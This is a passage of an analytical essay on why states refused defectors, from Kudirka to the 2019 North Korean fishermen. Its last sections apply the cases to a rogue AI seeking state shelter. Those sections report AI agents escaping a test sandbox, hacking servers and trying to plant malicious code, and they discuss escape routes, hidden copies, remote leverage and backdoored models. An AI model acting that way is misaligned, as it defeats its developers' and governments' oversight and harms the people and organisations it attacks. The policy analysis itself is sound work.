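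The Korea Times' *Ex-top officials of Moon Jae-in gov't found guilty* (2025) reports that South Korea told the North on 5 November that it intended to return the men, handed them over on 7 November at Panmunjom, the truce village on the border, and returned the boat the next day. Officials had blindfolded the men and tied their hands, and when one realised where he was, they dragged him to the line. According to The Korea Times (2022), this was the first time the South had sent defectors back to the North against their will.

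The government had meant to keep the return secret, but on the day of the handover a photojournalist photographed a text message about it on a security official's phone. Even the United Nations Command, which had given permission to use Panmunjom, did not know that the men were unwilling, according to a later unification minister quoted in Daum's *Prosecutors busy researching fishermen repatriation case*.

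### The government's reasons

The Unification Ministry, which handles relations with the North, said the men were serious, non-political criminals. It said they therefore fell outside the law that protects North Korean escapees, could not be refugees, and might threaten South Koreans' lives if allowed to settle, according to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Deports Two From North to Likely Abuse* (2019). The ministry also said it could not trust their stated wish to defect.

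Chung Eui-yong, formerly President Moon Jae-in's national security adviser, gave the fullest defence in a 2022 statement, which Lee reports in *Jeong Eui-yong*. He said the men had never planned to come south. After the killings they had sailed home, meaning to sell the squid and hide in the mountains, and they fled only when the police arrested their accomplice. They said nothing about defecting until they were ashore. Chung also argued that if the government had let them stay, they would have gone free, because South Korea could not realistically have punished them. Their confessions would not have been enough for a conviction, he said, and no South Korean court had ever tried North Koreans for killing other North Koreans in the North.

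Chung's point about punishment is the most serious argument for the return, since few governments would want to release two people who had probably killed 16 others. But the argument depends on the confessions being too weak for a court and yet strong enough to justify sending the men to probable execution. The government also had evidence besides the confessions. Chung himself said that the men's statements matched military intelligence about the accomplice's arrest, and investigators had the boat where the killings supposedly took place until the government gave it back.

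Some South Koreans doubted that the killings happened as described. The Korea Times (2024) pointed out that the boat was only 16 metres long and 3.7 metres wide, which made it hard to see how three men could have killed 16 others aboard. The killings probably took place. Prosecutors later alleged that Suh Hoon, the head of the National Intelligence Service, was already calling the men murderers before the navy caught them, so he must have had information that did not come from their confessions. But nobody tested the evidence in court, and the best physical evidence is now in North Korea.

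The argument that the men did not sincerely want to defect is weaker. According to the indictment, described in Asia Economy's *Prosecutors*, Suh asked his deputy whether people who had killed 16 others could really have come wanting to defect, and answered, "They came to save themselves." He was probably right, but the need to save themselves gave them a strong reason to want to stay. The indictment also alleges that Suh's agency and the president's security office began discussing a return on 1 November. If so, officials were considering sending the men back before anyone could have asked them what they wanted.

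### Citizens, refugees and torture

Article 3 of South Korea's constitution defines the country's territory as the whole Korean peninsula, so the South treats North Koreans as its own citizens. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Choi Min-kyung, whom China had forcibly returned to North Korea in 2008, relied on this when she sued the North's government in a Seoul court. Their citizenship also undermines the ministry's argument that the fishermen could not be refugees, because people do not need refugee status to stay in their own country. Human Rights Watch argued that South Korea could have arrested the two men on suspicion of murder and tried them.

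The return would have been unlawful even if South Korea had treated the men as foreigners. Article 1F can exclude a suspected murderer from refugee status, but South Korea has also joined the UN Convention against Torture, which forbids returning anyone, including criminals, to a country where there are substantial grounds to expect torture. Human Rights Watch cited a 2014 UN inquiry that found North Korea tortured, imprisoned and killed people whom other countries had forcibly returned.

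Officials had heard some of these objections before the return. The indictment says Suh's staff opposed it twice. On 4 November a legal adviser in the president's office told a meeting there was no legal basis for it. Noh Young-min, Moon's chief of staff, allegedly replied that the special relationship between the two Koreas made it possible, and told the adviser to find more legal grounds by that afternoon.

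### Did Seoul act to please Pyongyang?

Critics said Moon's government returned the men to improve relations with North Korea. Relations had cooled after a summit between the American and North Korean leaders collapsed in Hanoi that February, and Moon wanted Kim Jong-un to attend a summit with South-East Asian leaders in South Korea at the end of November. North Korea's state media later disclosed that Moon had sent Kim an invitation on 5 November, the day Seoul offered to return the fishermen.

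Chung called the accusation groundless. He said the North had never asked for the men and would have been more interested in getting back political defectors than murderers. His second point is fair, but the first does not help him much, because a government may be even more pleased by a favour it did not request. In 2022 Noh defended the return as being in the "national interest" (이, 2022, *Moon's aide says repatriating fishermen was right move*), a phrase that could cover either explanation.

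The evidence for the diplomatic motive is circumstantial. In Asia Economy's account of the indictment, the remarks attributed to Suh and Noh are about the killings and the law, and do not mention the summit. Prosecutors at first decided against charges and changed their minds only after Yoon Suk Yeol, a fierce critic of Moon's policy towards the North, became president in 2022. But danger to the public cannot explain the hurry, because the men were in custody and could not hurt anyone while lawyers studied the case. Officials may have wanted to please Pyongyang, or to get rid of an awkward case before the public heard of it.

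### The officials on trial

Under Yoon, the Unification Ministry released photographs and video of the handover in July 2022, and prosecutors charged four officials the following February. On 19 February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court found Chung, Suh, Noh and the former unification minister, Kim Yeon-chul, guilty of abusing their power. It set prison terms of ten months for Chung and Suh and six months for the other two, but deferred the sentences, which would lapse after two years if the men did not reoffend.

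The judges were lenient partly because no rules covered such a case. They asked whether it was right to punish only the officials without first improving the system, according to Asia Economy's *Moon Administration's 'Forced Repatriation of North Korean Fishermen'* (2025). They also suspected that politics lay behind the charges, according to Talk With Rattan's *South Korean Officials Convicted Over Forcibly Sending North Koreans Home* (2025). But they objected that the government had decided in only two days and carried out the decision in five, and they found that it had denied the fishermen a fair trial.

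On 21 October 2026, the Seoul High Court imposed harsher sentences, giving Chung and Suh 18 months, suspended for three years, and Kim one year, suspended for two, according to The Korea Herald's *3 ex-officials appeal to top court over 2019 deportation of N. Koreans* (2026). It acquitted Noh because it was not convinced that he had taken part in the decision. The judges treated the fishermen as South Korean citizens whose basic rights the officials had violated. They added that the return had frightened North Koreans already settled in the South, according to 박's *'동료 16명 살해 탈북어민 강제북송' 1심 선고유예 정의용·서훈, 2심에선 집행유예* (2026).

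The three convicted men appealed to the Supreme Court on 27 October. The next day prosecutors decided to challenge Noh's acquittal, but not the court's decision to clear the other three of preparing false documents, according to The Korea Times' *Prosecution not to appeal partial acquittal of ex-officials in 2019 deportation* (2026).

Im Jong-seok, another of Moon's former chiefs of staff, attacked the ruling, asking whether South Korea now had to accept anyone who fled the North, however terrible their crimes, because they were citizens (이, 2026, *임종석, 탈북어민 강제북송 유죄 판결에...“흉악범 무조건 품어야 하나”*). Under the High Court's reasoning it probably does, but it can imprison them. Chung may be right that a prosecution would have failed, though his government never tried one. If so, the South would have had to live with two likely murderers.

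An uneventful case soon afterwards shows South Korea's usual practice. On 3 November 2026 a North Korean fishing boat turned up adrift in international waters with seven men aboard. More than three weeks later South Korea sent six of them home and let the seventh stay at his request, and it will protect him as a defector, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean fishing boat repatriated, with 1 crewman opting to stay* (2026).

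### Danger from the person, danger from the pursuer, and pretexts

Officials who call someone too dangerous to shelter may mean that the person could hurt people, that the state pursuing the person could do so, or neither. One way to tell which danger is involved is to ask what would happen if the receiving state locked the person up.

The fishermen could not have harmed the South Korean public from prison, so the danger they posed was a reason to detain them and, if possible, try them. It was a reason to return them only if South Korea would otherwise have had to release them, so Chung's argument depends heavily on the claim that no court could convict them.

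Imprisoning a fugitive does not protect the host country from the state pursuing him. If Syria had jailed Öcalan but refused to give him up, Turkey could still have attacked. Syria could end the threat only by getting rid of him or by being strong enough to resist. A host under this kind of pressure has little reason to examine the person's record and may give up someone who has never harmed anybody. South Korea faced no such threat over the fishermen, since by Chung's own account the North had not asked for them.

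Germany's fear doesn't quite fit either description. A trial would have put Öcalan behind bars, and Turkey would hardly have attacked Germany for trying him. Schröder's government expected that arresting him would lead to violence in German cities by his supporters and their opponents.

An accusation is a pretext when officials use it to justify a decision they made for other reasons. The Soviet captain's claim that Kudirka had stolen 3,000 rubles is a clear example, because the captain wanted him back whether or not he had stolen anything. The Americans had already decided to return Kudirka, so they did not need the claim as an excuse.

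The accusation against the fishermen, by contrast, came from the receiving state, South Korea, and was supported by the men's confessions and some independent intelligence. It was also more than a pretext, because South Korea had previously accepted North Koreans who asked to stay and would almost certainly have kept these two if it had not thought they were murderers. But even if the accusation was true, it does not explain well why South Korea sent the men and their boat away within a week, since the killings were a reason to detain the men and examine the boat.

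## Which considerations decided the refusals

South Korean officials gave several reasons for returning the fishermen, and officials in most of the other cases also had more than one. Comparing the cases makes it easier to tell which reasons decided a refusal and which were merely present. The table includes Fang and Chen, whom the United States sheltered, because a problem that was also present in their cases cannot by itself explain why it refused someone else.

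| Case | Who decided | What they knew of the person's value | Doubts about good faith | What they wanted from the origin state | Way out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouzenko, Canada, 1945 | Prime minister | He had documents, which nobody had read | Doubts about his motives | No quarrel with a wartime ally | Already in Canada | Canada took him in the next day |
| Kudirka, US, 1970 | Admiral on sick leave, through the acting district commander | Radio operator; nobody asked more | Raised by a diplomat who did not decide | Fishing talks | Yes, by sailing away | Ten-year sentence; released in 1974 |
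| Tolkachev, US, 1977–78 | CIA headquarters | Nothing at first, then two pages on aircraft electronics | Strong | No incident before a visit by the secretary of state | He did not ask to leave | The CIA answered after seven approaches |
| Medvid's first night, US, 1985 | Two Border Patrol agents | They took him for an ordinary deserter | None recorded | Nothing they considered | Already ashore | More interviews, then he went home |
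| Fang, US, 1989 (sheltered) | Diplomats discouraged him; Washington overruled them | Famous, no secrets | None | Little, as relations were collapsing | Only with Beijing's consent | Nearly 13 months in the embassy, then Britain |
| Mitrokhin, US, 1992 | CIA officers, perhaps with Washington | "Only a librarian", in one account | Suspected fakes | Nothing known | Yes; the British got him out | Britain took him and his archive |
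| Öcalan, several states, 1998–99 | Heads of government | Useful to Syria as leverage | None | No war (Syria); gas sales (Russia) | Each host could send him on | Turkish officials arrested him in Nairobi |
| Wang, US, 2012 | State Department, after informing the White House | Rated marginal | About his character | A smooth visit by Xi Jinping | Only with Beijing's consent | 15-year sentence |
| Chen, US, 2012 (sheltered) | Secretary of state | Famous, no secrets | None | A successful annual dialogue | Only with Beijing's consent | In New York within four weeks |
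| Fishermen, South Korea, 2019 | President's security adviser and intelligence chief | None apparent | Doubts that they sincerely wanted to defect | Kim Jong-un's attendance at a summit | Already in South Korea | Returned in five days; a court convicted four officials in 2025, a higher court cleared one of them in 2026, and further appeals are pending |

### The diplomatic calendar

Kudirka's case best fits the explanation that officials refused defectors to protect diplomatic talks or visits, because Ellis gave the fishing talks as his reason on a recorded call while the decision could still be changed. CIA headquarters also had an upcoming visit in mind when it first ignored Tolkachev, but it refused him again a year later for other reasons. Chen's case fits worst, because Clinton took him in a week before talks she was due to attend.

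A meeting close to the date of a refusal is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. If two governments hold one important meeting a month, anyone who asks for shelter will do so within about two weeks of one. The United States nearly always had some business pending with the Soviet Union or China, so critics could find a summit or a visit to blame for almost any refusal. The timing of Xi's visit or of Moon's invitation to Kim is strong evidence only if an official acted on it, and in both cases the officials gave other reasons.

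Öcalan's hosts, Syria and Russia, had concerns that would have remained if he had arrived a month later. Syria feared an invasion, and Russia wanted to sell gas.

### Provocation and the way out

Fear of a provocation explains the first refusals of Tolkachev well, but it hardly explains Wang's departure, since no official quoted on Wang suspected that Beijing had sent him. The fear is most reasonable where the would-be defector's government can punish whoever responds to him. In Moscow, the KGB could expose and expel any CIA officer who met a plant. Canada faced much less danger from Gouzenko because it could have held him in Ottawa and read his papers before deciding anything. The fear played no part in Kudirka's return because Ellis had made his decision before anyone raised the possibility of a provocation.

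Wang's case best fits the explanation that people were refused because they had no way out, since Chinese security officers had surrounded the consulate. But the Americans sheltered Fang and Chen, who had no way out either. Kudirka's case fits worst, because he was on an American ship that was already moving away when Soviet sailors recaptured him. In six of the eight refusals in the table, the person had a way out or had already reached the territory of the state they asked for refuge.

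In a recent case in Thailand, fear of the origin state was a factor even though the government had an alternative to returning people. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports that Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men, members of a mostly Muslim minority, to China in February 2025, although other countries had offered to resettle them. The men had spent more than a decade in Thai immigration detention, so the government had not run out of time. A deputy foreign minister said that returning them helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China".

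### The applicant's character

An explanation based on character fits the two fishermen best, since South Korea normally lets North Koreans stay if they ask to but refused these two as murderers. Kudirka is again the worst fit, because the theft his captain alleged played no part in the decision to return him.

A bad record has not always kept people out. The United States accepted Pacepa, the Romanian intelligence chief, and Germany declined to try Öcalan although it had a warrant for his arrest. Officials also sometimes emphasise a person's character afterwards. Clinton made her best-known remarks about Wang's brutality more than a year after he left the consulate, while defending the decision.

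Research on ousted rulers suggests that a violent past has become a greater obstacle to exile. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) found that leaders who had presided over atrocities once went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely to flee abroad. Krcmaric attributes the change to the arrest and extradition of several former rulers, which made exile less safe. The figure therefore partly reflects rulers who decided not to go, and does not measure how many asked for shelter and were refused.

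### Deciding before anyone had looked

Medvid's first night ashore is the clearest example of junior officials deciding in a hurry. Two agents sent him back after an hour's telephone interview, without consulting anyone. Öcalan's case fits this pattern least, since prime ministers dealt with him over several months and knew exactly who he was.

This explanation combines the officials' low rank, haste and ignorance, and the table suggests that ignorance matters most. Low rank cannot explain Gouzenko's refusal, because Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, made that decision. Haste explains little about Tolkachev's case, because headquarters kept him waiting for more than a year. But King had not read Gouzenko's papers, nobody asked Kudirka what a radio operator might know, and headquarters had only an anonymous note to judge Tolkachev by when it first ignored him. The Americans who met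 Mitrokhin probably did not study his papers closely either.

The reversals show what changed between two responses to the same person. Gouzenko was the same man fleeing the same country, but the Soviet break-in changed the politics somewhat, and then the police read his documents. Tolkachev got a reply after he had sent more material and the Pentagon had asked for the kind of information he was offering. Fang gave the embassy no new information between his two visits, but his case reached officials who could set the usual rules aside. In Medvid's case, too, the Americans tried much harder once Washington knew about him.

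Each of these changes therefore followed better information or the involvement of a more senior decision-maker, but neither guarantees that a defector will be accepted. CIA headquarters still turned Tolkachev down in January 1978, after seeing a sample of his material. Wang's case went to Washington within hours, and very senior officials decided to return the fishermen.

### Refugees from rival states

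Ten cases are too few to show how much foreign policy usually matters, but several researchers have measured its influence on the treatment of refugees. In *The Refugee of my Enemy is my Friend*, Jackson and Atkinson (2019) used UN refugee agency figures to study how many refugees each country accepted from every other country each year from 1960 to 2006.

The number of refugees accepted is usually zero, either because the state refused people or because nobody was fleeing. The statistical model first uses conflict and repression in the origin state to estimate whether there were any refugees to accept, then estimates what raises or lowers the number accepted.

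They also distinguished between rivalries over ideology, territory and international influence. In the raw figures, a state had a 6.4 per cent chance of accepting any refugees from a given country, but a 35.2 per cent chance if that country was an ideological rival. The gap remained after they allowed for shared borders, wealth, population and other factors. The coefficient for ideological rivalry was 5.22 on a log scale, which means about 185 times as many refugees, though the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 39 to 890 times. Sharing a border had a similar effect, while rivalry over territory or influence had no clear effect.

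The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals over both ideology and influence. The model has a separate term for pairs with more than one kind of rivalry, which lowers the estimate. Adding the three coefficients (5.22 + 0.96 − 2.91) gives 3.27, or about 26 times as many refugees as between states that were not rivals. Only the first coefficient is statistically significant, so the figure is rough.

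Jackson and Atkinson think states accept refugees from an ideological rival because doing so supports their claim to have the better system. They point out that between 1988 and 2002 the United States accepted as many as 99 per cent of Cuban asylum seekers, but often fewer than 10 per cent of those from Guatemala and El Salvador. Moorthy and Brathwaite (2019), in *Refugees and rivals*, also studied rivalry as a reason countries receive refugees, but did not distinguish between types of rivalry.

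On this evidence, the officials who returned Kudirka and Medvid departed from usual American practice, which helps explain the public anger. When Gouzenko approached Canada, the Soviet Union was still formally an ally, so Canada had less reason to publicize his defection. The fishermen's case is harder to explain this way. The two Koreas were ideological rivals, but Moon wanted better relations with the North, and a label that stays the same for decades does not reflect such a change in policy.

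The reasons for protecting people also change over time. *Norms and Interests in US Asylum Enforcement* (Rosenblum and Salehyan, 2004) analysed how the United States treated asylum applicants from 42 countries during and after the Cold War. Security and diplomacy influenced decisions in the 1980s, but trade relations and the prevention of illegal migration replaced them in the 1990s. Human rights mattered in both decades, with no sign that they became more important relative to the government's own interests.

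Domestic politics also matters. *Understanding Decisions Made on Asylum Applications in Host Countries*, Issifou's study of 113 destination countries from 2000 to 2017, found that elections and political polarisation affected approvals in high-income countries but not in poorer ones. Voters may also be less willing than their government to welcome a rival's citizens. *Geopolitical Rivalry and Anti-Immigrant Sentiment*, a survey experiment in 22 countries, found that people discriminated so strongly against immigrants from rival states that they preferred immigrants who were racially and culturally less like themselves.

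Governments have written ideology into their asylum laws too. In *Protecting People or Promoting Ideologies?*, Rausis and Di Giuseppe (2026) collected the asylum clauses in the constitutions of all 193 UN member states since 1789. As of 2023, more than three-quarters of the most closed autocracies had such a clause, compared with about a third of liberal democracies. Albania's 1976 constitution, for example, offered sanctuary to foreigners persecuted for supporting "the revolution and socialism". These clauses show whom a government wanted to be seen protecting, but they are poor evidence of how its officials will treat people who ask for asylum.

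### Exiled rulers and returned dissidents

Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, traced every dictator who had gone into exile since 1946 and found that they had gone to 52 countries. Rulers from the developing world went overwhelmingly to their country's former coloniser. Fleeing dictators tended to avoid democracies, except for major powers that were their allies. The United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France had each taken at least five.

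These results cannot separate the ruler's preference from the host's willingness, because the data record only where people ended up. One of their examples still contrasts usefully with Öcalan's case. When Yahya Jammeh, the president of Gambia, lost an election and refused to leave in 2017, the United Nations and two African organisations promised that no country would be punished for taking him in, and he flew to Equatorial Guinea. Turkey, by contrast, had threatened to punish Öcalan's hosts, and within four months he had no country left that would take him. Kim (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to the exile of rebel leaders, so nobody knows how typical Öcalan's experience was.

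The closest research to these refusals is on governments that help other states seize their critics abroad. Cordell and Medhi's *Foreign countries are helping autocracies repress exiled dissidents* covers 608 detentions, unlawful deportations and similar handovers between 2014 and 2020. Host governments were more likely to cooperate when they traded heavily with the origin state and when their courts and police were less bound by law. Cambodia, for instance, deported 20 Uyghur asylum seekers to China after signing 14 trade deals with it.

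The cases involved 79 host countries and 31 origin countries. To find out what distinguished them, Cordell and co-authors compared them with 33,615 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Fewer than 2 per cent of the observations included a recorded case of cooperation. Most governments that host exiles are not known to have handed any over in a given year, even when trade gives them a reason to.

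Officials also sometimes openly cite economic interest. Kenya helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024, and Kenyan officials later defended this by citing the "national interest" and trade with Uganda, as Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan report. Moon's former chief of staff had used the same phrase about returning the fishermen.

Kopchick (2024), in *Sovereigns of Sanctuaries*, argues that host governments consider both the benefits they could get from the origin state and the backlash they would face from other countries, their own public and officials who act independently of the executive. This fits the cases of Fang and Chen, whose fame would have made refusing them politically damaging. It may also explain why Seoul wanted to return the fishermen in secret.

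### How far this applies to defectors

The effect sizes for refugees do not apply to individual defectors. A government that accepts thousands of refugees sets policy over months or years and gets most of the benefit from publicity. When a single defector arrives, officials may have only hours to decide, and the benefit may be information they must keep secret. The UN figures also count people only after a state has recognised them as refugees, so they exclude a person still talking to a guard at an embassy gate.

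The direction of the finding probably carries over to defectors whose choice is worth publicizing. Kudirka would have been a propaganda success for the United States, but nobody in Boston thought of him that way. Tolkachev offered no such benefit, because the CIA could use him only while his spying stayed secret. Rivalry made his information more valuable, but it also made the KGB more likely to send impostors.

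Results about rulers apply best to people whose identity and record are already public, such as Öcalan and to some extent Wang. They are of little use for understanding walk-ins, because a host doesn't need to verify a fallen president's identity.

The handover studies are the best guide to how states treat individual wanted people, and like the table, they show that the origin state's leverage matters. But they mostly describe partner states doing each other favours. In 1970 the United States had strong courts and little to fear from Soviet trade pressure, so this research would have predicted that Kudirka would stay. His return depended on a few officers who consulted almost nobody, and country-level data cannot capture that.

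### The refusals nobody hears about

Nobody has counted all the people who have asked a foreign state for shelter, so nobody can say what share were refused or whether that share is rising. The known refusals are also a biased sample. A person who is turned away from an embassy and quietly goes home has good reason never to mention it, and the officials who refused them have no reason to mention it either. Refusals tend to become public when witnesses see the person dragged away, or when the person turns out to have been valuable.

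This could easily make careless refusals look more common than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials refuse 80 people after a proper review and 20 without looking at what they offer. If 1 in 20 of the careful refusals and half of the careless ones become known, the public will hear about 4 careful refusals and 10 careless ones. Careless refusals would then make up 71 per cent of the known cases but only 20 per cent of the total.

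The reversals are a similarly biased sample, since a volunteer whom the CIA turned away for good would probably not appear in its published histories. They show that new information can reverse a refusal, but not how often it does.

Larger data sets have gaps too. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, had recorded 780 incidents since 2014 in which host governments helped a state pursue its exiles. Cordell and Medhi note that it has called the recorded cases of such repression only the "tip of the iceberg". Kopchick searched news reports to find out how host states responded, which would miss a government that acted without attracting attention.

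Seven of the ten rows in the table concern American decisions, but the United States does not necessarily refuse more people than other countries. Far more is public about American refusals than about Soviet or Chinese ones, because Congress holds public hearings, American archives eventually open, and former officials write memoirs. The table may therefore reflect American habits, such as referring difficult cases to Washington, that other states do not share.

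A biased sample can still disprove a general rule, though frequencies drawn from it are unreliable. Chen's case shows that an approaching summit does not always lead to a refusal, and Fang's shows that the lack of an exit does not always lead to one either. The US State Department could probably produce the most accurate count, since its 2009 guidance told embassies to report most refusals to Washington, but it has not published one.

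## What the refusals predict for a rogue AI seeking shelter

A rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of its developer and any other authorised operator. If one asked a government for protection, officials would have to judge its value, its honesty and how angry its home country would be, as they did with Gouzenko, Tolkachev and Wang. Those cases are the nearest precedents, though a computer program differs from a person in ways that change some of the answers.

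A rogue AI system might send a request for shelter to an embassy or an intelligence service. A person might also act for it, such as an employee who leaves the developer with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Or the authorities might discover the system already running in one of their country's data centres. In each case the origin state is the country where the developer is based. Saying that a system "asks" for shelter means only that it sends a message with that content, whether or not it has wishes.

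### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models were apparently looking for information that would help them complete it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

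The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported similar behaviour soon afterwards. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes its finding that some agents had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. *US v China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, cites news from September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

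The OpenAI models were pursuing a task people had set them, not trying to leave their developer. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, objects to the phrase "going rogue" for this reason, and says the agents in the Anthropic case only did what humans had told them to do. If he is right, a request for shelter could also be a by-product of a task. An agent told to keep a program running might ask anyone with a spare server. The request alone would not show that the system had broken with its developer, so officials would need to find out what instructions it was following.

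These incidents also suggest that a government is more likely to encounter a rogue AI as its victim than as its potential host. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) attributes the Hugging Face incident to flaws in developers' security and in the rules that govern developers. Officials who see an escaped system as the result of such flaws will call in their cyber-defence staff, whose job is to shut it out.

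### What the United States and China have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

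The sentence that sets up the channel doesn't mention returning a rogue system or refusing to run one. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

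EconoTimes also reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. As described, the United States would tell China if an American model escaped. It is unclear whether China would have to tell the United States if it found the model, which is what the origin state would most want to know.

Even a firm duty to report would not guarantee that reports arrived, as Medvid's first return showed. A channel between Washington and Beijing would depend on somebody at a cloud company or an embassy recognising a rogue AI and telling their superiors.

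The talks originally had a narrower aim. In May 2026 Bessent said they would focus on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor. That aim covers a person who steals a model and takes it to another country, but it gives little guidance on what a government should do if it is offered one.

### What exercises and scenarios assume

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran in 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack nobody could trace had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

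The players' response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a possible move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, and they wished they had set up a private channel beforehand. They recognised that they could hardly do both at once. They also worried that China and other states would exploit the crisis.

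No government in the exercises shelters the AI or is asked to, so the players never had to decide whether to refuse. They also faced an AI that had killed people and did not communicate. A system that arrived with an offer and had no known victims would be a harder test of their willingness to cooperate. Because the players took the role of American officials, their answers are poor evidence of what Beijing would do.

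The players thought it would be valuable to capture and analyse versions of the rogue model, so even a government that wants to destroy a rogue AI has a reason to keep a copy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control of a very powerful one. In either case, the rivals may sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

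A state that took in a rival's most advanced model would make itself a target, as Syria did by keeping Öcalan. But a state that feared its rival's lead would also have a strong reason to want the model. The threat of sabotage deters a host only if its enemies know it has the model, so it would encourage states either to refuse a rogue AI or to hide it.

*Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario in which there are about 100,000 copies of rogue AIs by November 2026 and about a million by the following April. Many countries make it a crime to pay or help them, while some welcome the extra labour. About a fifth of the rogue AIs in November began with state resources and carry out cyberwarfare, partly because their country of origin is hard to identify.

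The scenario also describes shelter that needs no government. A cloud company, or one of its employees, notices that a powerful AI has been renting its computers. Reporting this would probably lead the authorities to confiscate the weights without compensation, so the discoverer copies them and sells access instead. The episode is fictional, but the incentive is plausible, so a rogue AI might never need to ask a state for shelter. It would have more reason to ask if governments made cloud companies check their customers thoroughly, as they do later in the scenario.

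### Returning the system and keeping it

A state had to choose between admitting a defector like Kudirka and returning him, but it can do both with an AI. If it receives the model's weights, it can copy the file, send the original back, and tell the origin state that it has behaved correctly. This probably changes the prediction more than anything else.

A state that lets a human walk-in stay gains whatever it could not learn from an interview, but a copy of a model's weights gives it nearly everything the model can do. Even officials who wanted the system would have little reason to grant the protection it asked for once they had that copy. They could run it in a locked facility, study how its developer built it, or use it to improve their own models.

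This only works if the state gets the weights. A system could keep them on computers elsewhere and offer its services remotely, as Wang kept his papers while he told his story. This would create the bargaining problem that Tolkachev called a vicious circle, because the state would not want to commit itself without the weights, and the system would lose its leverage by sending them.

A state could also hide an AI more easily than a person. Police or soldiers surrounded the buildings that sheltered Wang and Fang, but a government data centre running a copy of a model would look like any other data centre. The developer may not know how many copies exist. Secrecy would reduce the diplomatic damage from accepting the AI, but it would also remove the publicity that made it hard to turn Fang and Chen away.

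A state could hide a rogue AI from journalists more easily than from spies, as Canada found with Gouzenko. Running a large model takes specialised chips and staff, and each person who knows about it could talk.

A state would also face fewer legal obstacles to returning an AI system. An AI has no nationality and is not a legal person, so the rule of non-refoulement would not protect it. This may matter less than it seems, since the rule did not save Kudirka or the two fishermen. But South Korean courts later convicted officials for returning the fishermen, and an official who returned or deleted an AI would not risk such a trial.

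A person who brought the weights would keep the ordinary protections. The state could admit an engineer who would face persecution at home and still send back or delete the model. It could also keep the model and return the engineer, although that would discourage others from bringing models.

### What the model would be worth

A rogue AI's value to a state depends on how far the state's own developers are behind the AI's. A country with better models would mainly want to know how the system had escaped. A country some months behind could save much money and research, provided it had enough computing power to run the model. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, China steals a leading American model for a similar reason. A country with few chips would gain less, but it could sell or trade the weights to a country with more.

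A rogue AI's value to a host could also disappear quickly. Tolkachev's documents stayed useful for years because the Soviet Union needed years to replace its radars. A model loses its lead when a developer releases a better one, and a model whose weights are already public is worth almost nothing to a host that can download it. Officials who took a year to decide, as the CIA did with Tolkachev, might no longer want the model by then.

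Jackson and Atkinson think states welcome an ideological rival's refugees for their propaganda value. Propaganda would probably add little to a state's reasons for sheltering an escaped AI, because boasting about it would more likely frighten the state's own citizens. The large effect of ideological rivalry on refugee numbers is therefore a poor guide here. Rivalry would matter mostly by making a state want to catch up with its rival.

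### A planted or sabotaged model

The equivalent of a false defector is a model that the origin state has planted. It might contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal, or it might quietly do poor work. A host that connected such a model to its networks could lose far more than the few officers the CIA risked in Moscow.

In the invented example of human volunteers, a service that stood to gain 10 points or lose 40 had to be 80 per cent sure that an offer was genuine. If a sabotaged model could do 990 points of damage, the host would have to be 99 per cent sure:

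990 / (10 + 990) = 0.99

Testing would help less with a model than it did with Tolkachev's documents. Tests can show that a model is capable, but a backdoor may stay hidden until a signal triggers it. Capability is still some evidence of good faith, because a state would hesitate to give its rival an advanced model as bait, though it might give away last year's model.

The host could reduce the damage by running the model only on computers with no outside connection, as the CIA reduced its risk by leaving Tolkachev a package instead of meeting him. If isolation cut the possible loss from 990 points to 40, the threshold would fall back to 80 per cent. But ABC News reported that OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly "highly isolated" environment, so a cautious government would not assume that isolation was complete.

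The more convincingly a rogue AI shows that it has escaped its developer's control, the more dangerous it looks to a potential host. If people who knew the system well could not control it, the host has reason to doubt that it can, whereas a planted model is at least under somebody's control. Human defectors mostly do not face this problem. Evidence that Kudirka had really broken with the Soviet Union was a reason to trust him.

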